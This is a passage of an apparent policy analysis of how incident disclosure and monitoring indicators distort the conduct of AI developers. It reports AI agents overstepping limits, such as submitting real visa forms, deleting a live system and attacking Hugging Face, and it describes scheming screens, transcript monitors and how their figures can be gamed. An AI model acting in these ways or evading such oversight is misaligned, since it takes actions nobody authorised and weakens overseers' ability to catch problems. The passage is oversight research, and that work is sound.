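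OpenAI's September policy covers some of this gap. Any employee can report a suspected incident, even if it harmed no one, and the company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. Cases that need a larger investigation can take longer. OpenAI's own senior safety staff decide which cases need investigating, so the company could delay an embarrassing one by saying it needs a larger investigation. English ambulance services had similar discretion over which calls counted as life-threatening. Nobody has reported OpenAI delaying a case this way, and it plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers and regulators.

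The response to Anthropic's October disclosure may make it harder for developers to stay silent about incidents. A model in testing was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form, but it submitted applications on the real website. The State Department processed none of them. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the White House then said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and that its task force began designing a reporting process. Practices that federal agencies published the following week remain voluntary. If every developer had to report incidents, one company's report would be a weaker sign that it is worse than its competitors. But if reports bring punishment, the requirement could also lead companies to search less for problems or hide what they find. Timothy Laseter, a business professor quoted by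 Buie-Moltz, called hiding vulnerabilities for fear of automatic penalties "the worst scenario".

### Caution and flag avoidance

Anthropic gave up useful work when it suspended its cybersecurity tests, which show what an attacker could do with its models. OpenAI also paused development for two weeks. Neither pause is good evidence of flag avoidance. Anthropic's tests had let models into real companies' systems, and an overseer who knew everything would have wanted the tests stopped until Anthropic had fixed the fault. Anthropic stopped them a week before it told the public, so it was not reacting to publicity about its own incidents, although OpenAI's incidents had already made news.

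A developer can pause its tests both to repair them and to avoid flags. The pause would look more like flag avoidance if the developer did not resume the tests after repairing them, or dropped the ones most likely to produce an embarrassing result. It would then have fewer incidents to report only because it was testing less.

None of the 2026 incidents is a documented case of a developer distorting its conduct to avoid a flag. Google's silence comes closest, but Google gave a reason for it, broke no general duty to tell the public, and changed what people knew rather than what it did. OpenAI's late disclosures may have had the same motive, or the company may have had no procedure for publishing such cases. An investigator looking for distortion would need records of tests that developers planned and then cancelled, with the reasons they gave at the time.

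## Public signs proposed for spotting AI systems outside human control

In most of the 2026 incidents, the public learned what a model had done only when its developer or a journalist reported it. Some researchers want to detect such incidents without relying on developers. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) list 12 "observable traces" that an AI system may be operating outside human control. They interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as cybersecurity, AI safety and human rights investigation during a twelve-week project through the AI Governance Taskforce at Arcadia Impact.

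Bollinger and colleagues describe two ways people could lose control of AI. An AI agent might escape from its developer and gather computing power and money for itself, though current systems have not fully shown they can do this. Or an AI system might work inside an institution with full permission but pursue its assigned measure of success too far. They call this second kind "institutional compromise", and it is a form of drift. In their hypothetical case, a defence ministry's supply system spends six months rerouting goods for efficiency, with a plausible explanation for each decision, until forward positions run short of supplies in a conflict. They think monitors should give this kind more weight for now because it requires only abilities that AI systems already have. This kind also matters most for an AI-run organization.

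Bollinger and colleagues rate each sign for feasibility (roughly, how well monitors could pick it up) and for detection value. The ratings are expert judgments. They say that nobody has validated their framework against real incidents, "because none have been confirmed". A few weeks after they published, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, so researchers could now check which of the signs that attack left. That would show whether the signs appear when something has gone wrong, but not how often honest organizations show them.

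### The case for watching from outside

Developers do most of their safety testing before release, but problems can begin afterwards. In December 2025 a coding agent at Amazon's cloud-computing business, given a routine fault to fix, deleted and rebuilt the live system, which caused a 13-hour outage. The agent had permission to access the system, so there was no unauthorized access for a security alarm to detect.

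People also check an agent's work less carefully once it has proved useful. Several interviewees told Bollinger and colleagues that staff lose track of what their agents have done and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to give up. Outsiders with public records might notice this before the staff do, and they can start looking without waiting for a new law or a developer's cooperation.

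### A hypothetical charity

A hypothetical AI-run charity matches patients to clinical trials. With each patient's consent, its AI agents compare the patient's records with each trial's entry rules, then write to the patient and the doctor. A human board sets the charity's policies. The charity makes 2,000 matches a year, each worth an average of $20,000 to patients and medical research. These figures are invented.

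Such a charity could drift. For example, if the board judges the agents by the number of matches, the agents might gradually come to favour trials that accept patients quickly over trials that suit the patients. Each match would look reasonable, and the patients would not know what they had missed. If the matches lost half their value, the loss would be $20 million a year, so monitors would be right to look for this kind of drift.

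Now suppose monitors publicly name the charity although nothing is wrong. Hospitals cut off its access to records for three months while they investigate, and it misses 500 matches, so a flag costs C = $10 million. Bollinger and colleagues propose a monitoring body that would share its findings but have no power to punish, so hospitals and donors would impose the cost, much as depositors and creditors do when a bank looks weak.

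A charity that cares only about patients counts their whole gain as its own, so under the decision rule it drops an action only when d × C is more than that gain. It still has a reason to avoid flags, because a flag would stop it from helping later patients.

Nobody knows the real values of d. The table assumes that monitors give more weight to the signs that Bollinger and colleagues rate more highly.

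| What the charity wants to do | Feasibility and detection value of the sign | Gain per year | Assumed d (percentage points) | d × C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check every patient against every open trial, every week | High, high | 25 matches, $0.5m | 6 | $0.6m | Dropped |
| Use its most powerful model for routine letters | High, high | 40 matches, $0.8m | 6 | $0.6m | Goes ahead |
| Work through nights and weekends | Medium, low | 10 matches, $0.2m | 1 | $0.1m | Goes ahead |
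| Move money from clerks to computing | High, medium | 10 matches, $0.2m | 3 | $0.3m | Dropped |

### Thorough work and powerful tools

The three experts Bollinger and colleagues interviewed about behavior agreed that the best signs are in what a system produces. One such sign is doing far more than the task requires. Human attackers have limited time and energy, so they do as little as they need to, while an AI system might rework an entire program when changing a few lines would be enough.

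An AI system doing honest work has the same spare energy. Reading one more trial's entry rules takes the charity's agents almost no effort, so they check every patient against every open trial and repeat this each week as records and trials change. A human coordinator might check a dozen trials near the patient's home. If the charity checked only those to look ordinary, 25 patients a year would miss a trial. Most of them would probably have rare diseases, with their only suitable trial far away. They would never hear of it, so nobody would complain. Researchers would lose too, because trials for rare diseases would take longer to fill.

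Outsiders often cannot tell whether work is excessive, because they don't know what the task was. If the board told the agents to search every open trial, the task requires a full search. The charity could publish the instruction, but monitors would have to decide whether to believe it, and Bollinger and colleagues want them to treat AI companies' own safety disclosures as claims from an interested party.

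The Amazon outage suggests a narrower test, which is to look for unnecessary actions that are hard to reverse. The agent there caused harm by deleting something, while the charity's agents only read more than a person would. A monitor using this test would probably have caught the deletion and ignored the extra reading.

The other sign the experts favoured is a mismatch between means and ends, such as an attacker with the skill of a state's intelligence service going after something trivial. This is strange among humans because such skill is scarce and expensive. But an AI-run organization may use one powerful model for everything, since using it to write a letter costs little extra.

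Suppose the charity sends 20,000 letters a year about appointments and preparation for tests. Its most powerful model makes a serious mistake in 0.2% of them, and a weaker model does so in 1%. Switching to the weaker model would produce 160 more faulty letters a year, and if a quarter of those made a patient lose a place in a trial, the charity would lose 40 matches. The people harmed would be those with simple needs. In the table, those 40 matches outweigh the risk of a flag, so the charity keeps the more powerful model. It would switch if d rose above 8 points.

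### Night work and changing budgets

Bollinger and colleagues cite an AI agent that was active on a code-sharing site for 56 hours without a break, which no human could manage. Such activity is good evidence that an AI system is doing the work, but everyone already knows that about an AI-run organization.

The interviewees doubted that timing could be a main sign even for rogue systems. Two thought human working hours were too easy to imitate. A third said that an agent with plenty of time might, without intending to deceive, split a large job into ordinary steps and show no unusual timing. Bollinger and colleagues therefore rate the detection value of continuous activity as low.

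Keeping office hours would slow the charity down. A test result that arrived at 6 p.m. on Friday would wait 63 hours, until 9 a.m. on Monday. By then another patient may have taken the last place in a trial, but that patient gains what the charity's patient loses. The public as a whole loses only when the place stays empty or the charity's patient becomes too ill to join, so the table counts just 10 matches. Since d is small, the charity keeps working at night. But newspapers may find a system that runs all night more alarming than the experts do, and if that pushed d above 2 points, the charity would stop working at night.

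Budgets and official filings are easier to collect. Bollinger and colleagues suggest looking for purchasing that shifts to fewer suppliers, spending that departs from an institution's stated strategy, and contract changes that gradually widen what a system may do. Many institutions have decades of such records, so monitors can see when a pattern changed.

A successful AI-run charity would probably show all of these changes. It would move money from clerks to computing, buy most of its computing from one supplier, and let its agents take on another disease once the first had gone well. If it kept its clerks so that it looked steady, it would give up the 10 extra matches that the savings could have paid for. The clerks would keep their jobs for longer, which would offset some of the patients' loss.

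A new charity also has no long record of its own, so monitors would have to compare it with charities that people run, which spend their money very differently. Bollinger and colleagues accept that only insiders can tell whether a system's recommendations have departed from what the institution wants. At a nuclear plant, a bad reading brings inspectors who can look inside and then leave, but nobody has a duty to inspect the hypothetical charity and clear it of suspicion.

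### When the monitoring would be worth its cost

With the figures in the table, the charity gives up matches worth $0.7 million a year. False positives on the two things it continues to do add an expected cost of $0.7 million a year. Monitoring therefore costs each honest charity $1.4 million a year.

If monitors caught drift six months sooner than anyone else would, they would save $10 million for each charity that drifted. On those numbers, monitoring pays for itself only if at least about 14% of such charities begin to drift each year, which seems high. But if every d were a third as large, the charity would drop nothing, and the break-even rate would fall to about 5%. Monitoring would be worthwhile at a much lower rate for the defence ministry's supply system, where drift could lead to deaths in a war. The case for monitoring therefore depends heavily on what the system controls and how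 often the signs are misleading.

### False positives, baselines and commercial noise

Bollinger and colleagues asked experts how well the behavioral signs distinguish an autonomous AI system from a human misusing AI. They did not ask about an honest AI system doing its job, which is the case that matters to the charity. A high rating is therefore weak evidence about how often a sign would wrongly flag AI-run organizations.

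Suppose there are 1,000 of these organizations, 10 of which are drifting, and a sign appears in 9 of the 10. If it also appears in 3% of the honest ones, monitors would find about 30 false positives alongside the 9 real cases. If it appears in 30% of them, monitors would find 297 false positives. Bollinger and colleagues don't estimate how often the signs appear in honest organizations, but researchers could do so without waiting for a disaster by looking for each sign in AI-run businesses that independent auditors have found to be sound.

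Bollinger and colleagues recommend combining signs because none is enough alone. This reduces false positives if the signs' innocent causes are unrelated. If three signs each appear independently in 10% of honest organizations, only 1 in 1,000 will show all three. At an AI-run organization, however, thorough work, powerful tools and night work share an innocent cause, because AI systems do the work. Close to 10% of honest organizations might then show all three signs, so requiring all three would hardly reduce false positives.

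Some interviewees doubted the approach of looking for unusual behavior. A security engineer said of years of attempts to flag it automatically, "we never really succeeded at that". Hand-compiled lists of known attack patterns have worked better. One reason is that monitors need a baseline, a record of what is normal. Security teams do not record whether an attack involved AI, so nobody has the data to build one at scale.

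The same difficulty affects the method Bollinger and colleagues consider most reliable, watching internet traffic to the few companies that run the most powerful models. Ordinary software developers now send so much of this traffic that the amount alone reveals little.

A software engineer called it "futile" to try to tell agents from humans and preferred to ask whether an agent's output is harmful. This approach would be the easiest for honest organizations to follow. The charity, for example, could work all night and read every trial as long as its matches were good. But monitors would learn of harm only after it had begun, so this could not serve as an early warning.

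Interviewees also warned about commercial noise, because AI companies can gain attention from dramatic stories, including those about systems "going rogue". One social network was marketed as being only for AI agents, but later analysis suggested that people ran or directed a significant share of the accounts. Bollinger and colleagues advise monitors to treat an unverified report as a lead that needs other evidence.

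### How the Loss of Control Observatory screens reports

The list also includes conversations that users post online, with the highest rating for both feasibility and detection value. This sign has had the most practical use. The Loss of Control Observatory, at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, searches the social network X for evidence of *scheming*, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its users or developers do not share. It also counts related conduct, such as ignoring an instruction to stop. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, describe how they screened posts from October 2025 to March 2026:

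1. They collected 3,391,950 posts that mentioned AI, used words suggesting scheming or shock, and included an image or a link to a chat.
2. A cheap language model discarded 94.6% of them. It had instructions to keep borderline cases, and 183,420 posts remained.
3. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the rest from 0 to 9. Its instructions were to choose the lower score when unsure and to treat doubtful cases as ordinary errors. A score of 5 meant that there was clear evidence and that an innocent explanation was less likely than a scheming-related one. Only 895 posts scored 5 or more.
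4. They merged posts about the same event, which left 698 incidents. A single story about an agent deleting emails had produced 112 posts.

The scoring instructions also list common false positives, such as invented facts, refusals the developer intended, complaints about political bias, jokes, and users who deliberately provoked the behavior. The other signs need similar lists. The list for thoroughness could include extra reading that changes nothing, and the one for budgets could include changes a board openly approved.

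Even after this screening, the evidence for most incidents is modest. Of the 698, 516 scored 5, the lowest score that counted, one scored 8, and none scored 9. Shaffer Shane and colleagues tested the model's scoring on 52 posts that two human experts had also scored. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the experts agreed with each other at 0.70, and the model agreed with their joint score at 0.77. So the model scores posts much as the experts do, but both could be wrong about what happened. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that some of the most harmful cases, such as deleted databases, may have come from misunderstood instructions.

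The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9, while the number of posts that passed the first screening rose by a factor of only 1.7. More people were also using AI agents by then, and the Observatory has no count of conversations in which nothing went wrong, so it cannot tell whether the systems had become worse. Bordoloi, a columnist, argued that the report relied on its language where it should have relied on data, though he granted that the findings held some truth.

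The Observatory counted over 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly double the June number, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). But the Observatory had already counted 319 in the month to 12 March. Unless it changed its method, its monthly count must have fallen by about half between March and June, so a jump from one month to the next is weak evidence of a trend.

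The Observatory gives an organization like the charity little reason to change its conduct. It removes posters' names and mainly reports totals, although it does name some AI products. If a patient posted a puzzling exchange with the charity's agents, the national count would rise by at most one, and d would be close to zero. Monitors could also publish data on thoroughness, night work and budget changes only as trends across many organizations, but then they couldn't warn a hospital that one charity had begun to drift.

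## Proposed reporting on how much AI companies hand over to AI agents

Outsiders cannot tell whether an AI-run charity's agents still do what the board wants, but the charity can check. Apollo Research wants the leading AI companies to run such checks on their own research and report the results. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (November 2026), it proposes seven measures of how far these companies have delegated research work, review and decisions to AI agents. It calls this delegation *Handoff* and considers it complete once agents develop their own successors with no human direction, review or authorization.

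### Why Apollo wants a standard

No developer can yet guarantee that an AI system has the intended goals. Tests are also unreliable, as standard ones recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. Apollo therefore sees a significant chance that a company will unknowingly hand over its research to agents with the wrong goals. Those agents could influence how the next models are trained and tested, so that each generation passes the wrong goals on to a more capable one. People would find this harder to notice because they would mostly see what other agents had filtered and summarized.

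Competition pushes companies to hand more work to agents. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, of which agents work for 50 and people do five steps of 10 hours each. If agents can do a human step in almost no time, handing over one step shortens the project by 10%. Handing over the last one, when 60 hours remain, shortens it by 17%. So the incentive to remove people grows as fewer human steps are left. Human review of code was already the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Apollo cites a company finding that about 80% of the time in Claude's work sessions is spent waiting for a person.

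Companies already disclose some of this voluntarily, each in its own way. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much research AI performs, how well people oversee agents, and how the company divides its computing power. OpenAI reports that its research organization uses 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each human workday. Officials cannot compare the two companies on these figures. Apollo wants the US government's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) to set up a task force to write a common standard. Companies would then report to the government directly, in the safety reports that state laws require, or both, and outside assessors would check what they reported.

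Apollo has a commercial interest in these measures. In January, Apollo Research (2026) announced a product team that would start with tools for monitoring AI agents, and it has already tested monitors made by Anthropic and OpenAI. A standard that required more tests of monitors could bring it business. The measures may still be good, but CAISSI would have reason to ask people without that interest to help choose them.

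### The figures behind the proposal

Researchers rate how far AI has taken over a task on a scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). At level 3, "AI collaborates", agents do large parts of the task under close human direction. At level 4, "AI leads", they do most of it from a general request, while people supervise, correct and approve. Apollo reports, using Anthropic's figures, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

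Apollo's summary treats the 26% as a sign that companies increasingly leave safety assessments and deployment decisions to agents. The figure doesn't show that, because people still approve the result at level 4. Later in the report, Apollo describes decision-making as the least advanced part of Handoff and acknowledges that people still make the most consequential decisions. The 26% is better evidence that agents now make many of the smaller choices within a task.

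AI monitors read the transcripts of what Anthropic's agents do and raise an alert when a transcript looks harmful. (Apollo calls these alerts "flags", but each concerns a single transcript, not the company.) The monitors raise roughly 100,000 alerts a week, or one or two for every thousand transcripts. That implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. People read about 50 of them, at most one in a million.

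However, software first filters and summarizes the alerts, so the 50 that people read are not a random sample. If the software does this well, the 50 could include most of the serious cases. Outsiders cannot tell whether it does, and Anthropic acknowledged that it had not run extensive evaluations of the summarizing and human review. The share that people read therefore shows how much the company relies on its filter, but not how many problems the filter misses.

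### The seven measures

| Measure | What a company would report | What a bad result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws missed | Share of deliberately planted flaws, such as sabotaged code, that get past AI monitors and human reviewers | Real problems go unnoticed |
| Review time | Time from an agent's action to the alert, then to human review, then to a fix | People cannot keep up with the agents |
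| Automation level | The 0-to-5 rating for each kind of task, marking lines of research in which AI leads every task | Research is running without close human direction |
| Agents' resources | Computing power that agents can spend on experiments without asking, and their access to training runs and tests | Agents could pursue their own research on a large scale |
| Reserved decisions | A list of decisions that only people may make | The company has set few limits |
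| Bad proposals overridden | Share of deliberately planted bad proposals that people reject | People approve whatever agents suggest |
| Breaches | A description of each case in which an agent made a reserved decision | The limits do not hold |

No company has yet reported under such a standard. The ways described below that an honest company might improve its results are therefore inferences from the decision rule and the older cases, except where a source reports them.

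### Missed flaws and slow reviews

The American airport screening agency already tests its officers with planted flaws. It projects fake images of weapons onto their X-ray screens and records how often they notice. According to Apollo, nobody has published a comparable test of the people who review alerts at AI companies.

The result would depend heavily on what counts as a miss. Suppose a company plants 100 flaws. Its monitors raise alerts on 90, the filter passes 45 of those to people, and people recognize 36. Apollo proposes counting the flaws that neither monitors nor people identify. Read literally, that gives at most 10 misses. If a flaw counted as caught only when a person recognized it, there would be 64. An honest company could choose the first reading in good faith, because it follows the proposal's wording.

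A company could also lower its miss rate by planting flaws that are easy to spot, or by training reviewers on the kinds of flaws that tests usually contain. Such training takes time away from other problems. Apollo acknowledges that these tests probably overstate real performance anyway, because people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test.

Review time is the sum of three delays. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed, most of that time came after a person had started the review. A monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the company stopped the run two and a half hours after that.

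Apollo worries most about a surge. If an incident produced 5,000 alerts and people could read 50 a week, clearing them would take 100 weeks. Apollo adds that reviewers could probably work faster in an emergency, though perhaps not fast enough. The example assumes that a person has to read every alert. On Apollo's own figures, 5,000 alerts would add only 5% to the number Anthropic's monitors raise in an ordinary week, and at the usual rate the filter would pass two or three of them to people. The standard would therefore have to specify which alerts count. If it counted all of them, Anthropic's backlog would already be growing by almost 100,000 a week. If it counted only those passed to people, the company could shorten its review time by adjusting the filter.

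A company judged on review time also has a reason to raise fewer alerts. In the table below, people must read every alert, in random order, and a less sensitive monitor raises a tenth as many. The number of real problems is invented.

| | Sensitive monitor | Less sensitive monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 5,000 | 500 |
| Weeks needed to read them all | 100 | 10 |
| Real problems among the alerts | 50 | 40 |
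| Real problems found in the first 10 weeks | About 5 | 40 |
| Real problems that never reach a person | 0 | 10 |

The less sensitive monitor cuts review time by 90%. It may also be the better choice, because people find 40 problems in ten weeks with it instead of about 5. But ten problems are never shown to anyone, and if the most dangerous one is among them, the company has made things worse even though its reported review time has improved.

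The test with planted flaws would help here, because a less sensitive monitor would miss more of them. If a company raises more alerts, it misses fewer flaws but takes longer to review the alerts, so it cannot easily improve both figures by changing the monitor alone. Overseers now judge American transplant centers on a similar pair of measures, organ acceptance and survival.

Apollo anticipates that long review times may push companies to get around this by letting AI agents resolve alerts and stop suspicious work themselves. That might well be faster and safer in some incidents, but it would also increase Handoff, which the measure is supposed to reveal. Apollo therefore wants companies to report separately the alerts that agents resolve, with their own times.

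### Who directs the research

A company-wide share of AI-led work may not show whether AI leads entire lines of research. Suppose a company has ten lines of research with ten tasks in each, and AI leads 26 of the 100 tasks. Those tasks could be spread evenly across the ten lines, or they could include every task in two of them, which would then run without close human direction. Apollo wants companies to report each kind of task separately and mark any line that AI leads from start to finish.

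An honest company could avoid that mark by having one person in each line sign off one task. If that person reads the work carefully, overseers get what they wanted. Otherwise, the work goes on as before with a person's signature added, and it may still slow down. For example, an agent that finishes at 6 p.m. might wait 15 hours for a signature at 9 a.m.

Distinguishing level 3 from level 4 also requires judging whether people directed the work closely or only supervised it, and asking staff may not settle this. In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report was weak evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions. Later, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express'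 *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before, so either other steps were holding research back or staff had overestimated how much AI helped them.

A company might also want a high automation level. Investors may read it as a sign that the company is ahead of its competitors, and Anthropic published its 26% voluntarily. Officials could worry about the same number that pleases shareholders, so companies could differ on whether they wanted it to be higher or lower.

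If a company slowed its delegation to keep the number down, it would be hard to say whether the public had lost anything. Apollo would probably count a slower Handoff as a success, but someone waiting for a medical discovery that faster AI research might have brought would count it as a loss.

The measure of agents' resources is meant to show what agents could do once they choose their own direction. Apollo compares an agent that makes code run faster on AI chips with an automated researcher that designs new models. The first could use a lot of computing power without influencing how any later model behaves, so Apollo also asks which training runs and tests agents can access.

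A company could shrink the reported amount by approving agents' computing in large blocks. If a manager approves a month's computing in advance, none of it is strictly at the agents' discretion, although they still decide how to use it. A company could also report the allowance per agent instead of the total. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time in August, so a small-sounding allowance of 10 chip-hours each would total 300,000. Apollo's wording covers groups of agents that can coordinate, and a careful standard would add their allowances together.

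Or a company might actually cut the allowance. Agents would then skip small experiments that weren't worth a request, including some that would repeat a surprising result to check it. The company would look more cautious but catch fewer of its own mistakes.

### Who makes the final decisions

Apollo wants companies to list the decisions they will never leave to agents, which might include approving a large training run, releasing a model or weakening the oversight of agents. Anthropic has said it is considering human approval for certain decisions but has not yet specified which.

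A short list of decisions reserved for people makes a company look better on the other measures. Suppose agents accidentally make one in every 500 reserved decisions. A company that reserves 100 decisions a year would have a breach about once every five years, while a company that reserves 1,000 would have two a year. The more cautious company would appear to have less control over its agents. Apollo suggests that the government could draw up a general list of consequential decisions, which would let officials see what each company had left out.

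Reserving a decision for people achieves little if they approve whatever agents recommend. Apollo cites an Anthropic trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent had secretly been assigned to favor. The figure doesn't show how often people would have chosen that option without the agent, but it is high enough to justify testing. Apollo proposes planting bad proposals and counting how many of them people reject.

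Managers could raise that count by rejecting more proposals, both sound and bad. Suppose they now reject 60% of bad proposals and 5% of sound ones, and a stricter approach raises those rates to 85% and 20%. If agents make 400 sound proposals and 20 bad ones a year, the company stops 5 more bad proposals and loses 60 more sound ones. That is worthwhile only if a bad proposal does more than 12 times as much harm as a sound one does good. This might be true of proposals to release a dangerous model, but it probably isn't true of proposals to scale up an ordinary experiment.

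Apollo does not propose measuring how many sound proposals people reject. Testers could measure this by planting sound proposals among the bad ones, much as researchers test chatbots with harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

Reported breaches are the easiest of the seven for a company to reduce without changing what its agents do, because it can search its records less thoroughly. Suppose agents at each of two companies made 20 reserved decisions last year. If one company checks a tenth of its records, it will find about 2, and if the other checks half, about 10. As with the incidents that developers disclosed in 2026, the company that searches harder would look worse. Apollo asks companies to describe their breaches but not to state how many records they searched, and officials would need that number to correct for the difference.

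### A threshold that Anthropic set for itself

Apollo's measures are untried, but Anthropic already reports against one threshold of its own. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, includes a point of "dramatic acceleration". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic reaches this point when its models improve, or it expects them to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that by then the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to monitor everything inside its AI development. Crossing the threshold therefore brings extra work and expense, though no regulator requires them.

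In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of Anthropic's report was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR, which read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

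If a company were trying to avoid a threshold of 2, we would expect its figure to be just below 2, as many borrowers stay just inside their debt limits. But a single figure cannot show bunching, and an honest estimate could also fall there. Anthropic also gave METR the private version and let it publish its disagreement. On 2 November, in a filing for its stock market listing, the company warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The public wording in August was firmer than the private evidence justified, but nobody has shown that Anthropic chose it to avoid the threshold. If it did, this was reporting distortion. No source describes any useful research that Anthropic gave up.

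METR also assessed the speed of Anthropic's research directly over about 11 weeks from mid-August, using internal test scores, data on training and around 15 interviews with staff. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes the findings, METR's best estimate was that in October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Test scores alone gave 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreement within METR's team. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version, believes Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

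The range is so wide that a company could honestly claim to be on either side of a threshold of exactly 2. An outside assessor reduces that leeway only a little, because METR worked mostly with Anthropic's own data and was itself unsure.

METR found that the faster progress came mainly from AI helping people, and less from agents working on their own. A company could therefore keep its automation level modest while its research sped up dramatically. Officials would get little warning of this from Apollo's measures, which cover who does the work and who checks it. Anthropic's threshold, by contrast, concerns how fast the models improve.

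### Confidential reports and published ones

Apollo would accept confidential reports to the government, publication, or both. Publication lets outside researchers check the figures, but a company may then remove the evidence they need. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would help competitors go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

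Two weeks earlier, METR had published another review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which had no redactions and drew only on Anthropic's own risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but asked only for minor changes. The reviewers who had more access could not publish everything and had to ask readers to trust their judgment. The blogger thezvi would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of access, and suggested that Congress subpoena the full report.

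Apollo goes further and concludes that voluntary arrangements are unlikely to be enough in the long run. It points out that METR had also planned to verify how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety, but that this check was dropped partway through.

McCandlish's argument is strongest for information about what makes research faster. It hardly applies to a list of reserved decisions or to the share of bad proposals that managers reject. Companies could publish both, and confidentially report how much computing power agents control. It is harder to decide whether to publish miss rates, because customers would benefit from knowing them but a detailed breakdown could help someone exploit a gap.

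Confidential reporting should also reduce flag avoidance. A company could explain a bad monthly figure to officials without customers or investors reacting, much as a borrower explains a breach of its loan terms to its bank. But only officials could then act on the report. ETV Bharat notes that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, so the government might not act on a worrying figure that only it received.

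How strongly companies would react also depends on the consequences of a bad result. Apollo doesn't specify a threshold or a penalty, but it describes a lengthening review time as an "alarm bell" that might justify government intervention, and it mentions emergency or shutdown orders. Two bills in Congress would let the commerce and homeland security secretaries take emergency action.

Even a small chance of such an order could matter. Suppose a more sensitive monitor would be worth $3 million a year to the public and $0.3 million to the company, but would lengthen review time and so raise the chance of a shutdown order by 0.1 percentage points. If an order would cost the company $500 million, then d × C is $0.5 million, which is more than the company's $0.3 million benefit, so it leaves the monitor as it is. An extra alert is protective but makes the record look worse, as an operator's early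 manual scram does at a nuclear plant.

While the threshold is unknown, companies can only guess at d and C. Those that expect a harsh response may keep a wide margin, and those that expect none have little reason to change anything. CAISSI could collect the figures for a year or two before setting a threshold, which would give it a record of what companies reported when the figures had no consequences.

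## What the cases share, where they differ and what lowers the cost

Officials who set thresholds for AI companies can learn from overseers who have already tried several ways to limit the harm that indicators cause. The last row of the table covers the two 2026 proposals, which nobody has implemented yet.

| Case | What brings a flag | Cost of a flag | What organizations gave up | Strength of the evidence | What changed later |
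|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart surgery | High adjusted death rate | Lost patients and reputation | Operations on very ill patients | Good for the first four years, though studies conflict | New York stopped counting some of the sickest patients |
| Organ transplants | Far more failures than expected | Possible loss of Medicare funding | Some usable kidneys, probably some patients | Good for refused kidneys, weak for lasting harm | Medicare loosened the rule, then repealed it |
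| Company loans | Debt or another figure over its limit | Lender can demand the money or new terms | Investment, some of it worthwhile | Good for avoidance, moderate for lost investment | Fewer and looser limits |
| Banks | Using emergency loans or capital buffers | Creditors may leave | Cheaper loans, perhaps some lending | Strong for avoided loans, mixed for lost lending | Group auctions, less detailed publication, lower requirements |
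| Nuclear plants | Too many emergency shutdowns | Extra inspections at first | Possibly some early manual shutdowns | A stated concern, no documented case | The regulator tested another count and kept the old one |
| AI developers | Harmful answers, known incidents | Criticism, investigations, proposed laws | Answers to harmless requests, prompt disclosure | Good for refusals, but no proof of flag avoidance | Published refusal rates, a disclosure policy at OpenAI |
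| AI oversight proposals | Unusual activity, delegated research | Unknown | Possibly thorough work and sensitive monitors | Inference only | Not yet in use |

### What makes distortion more likely

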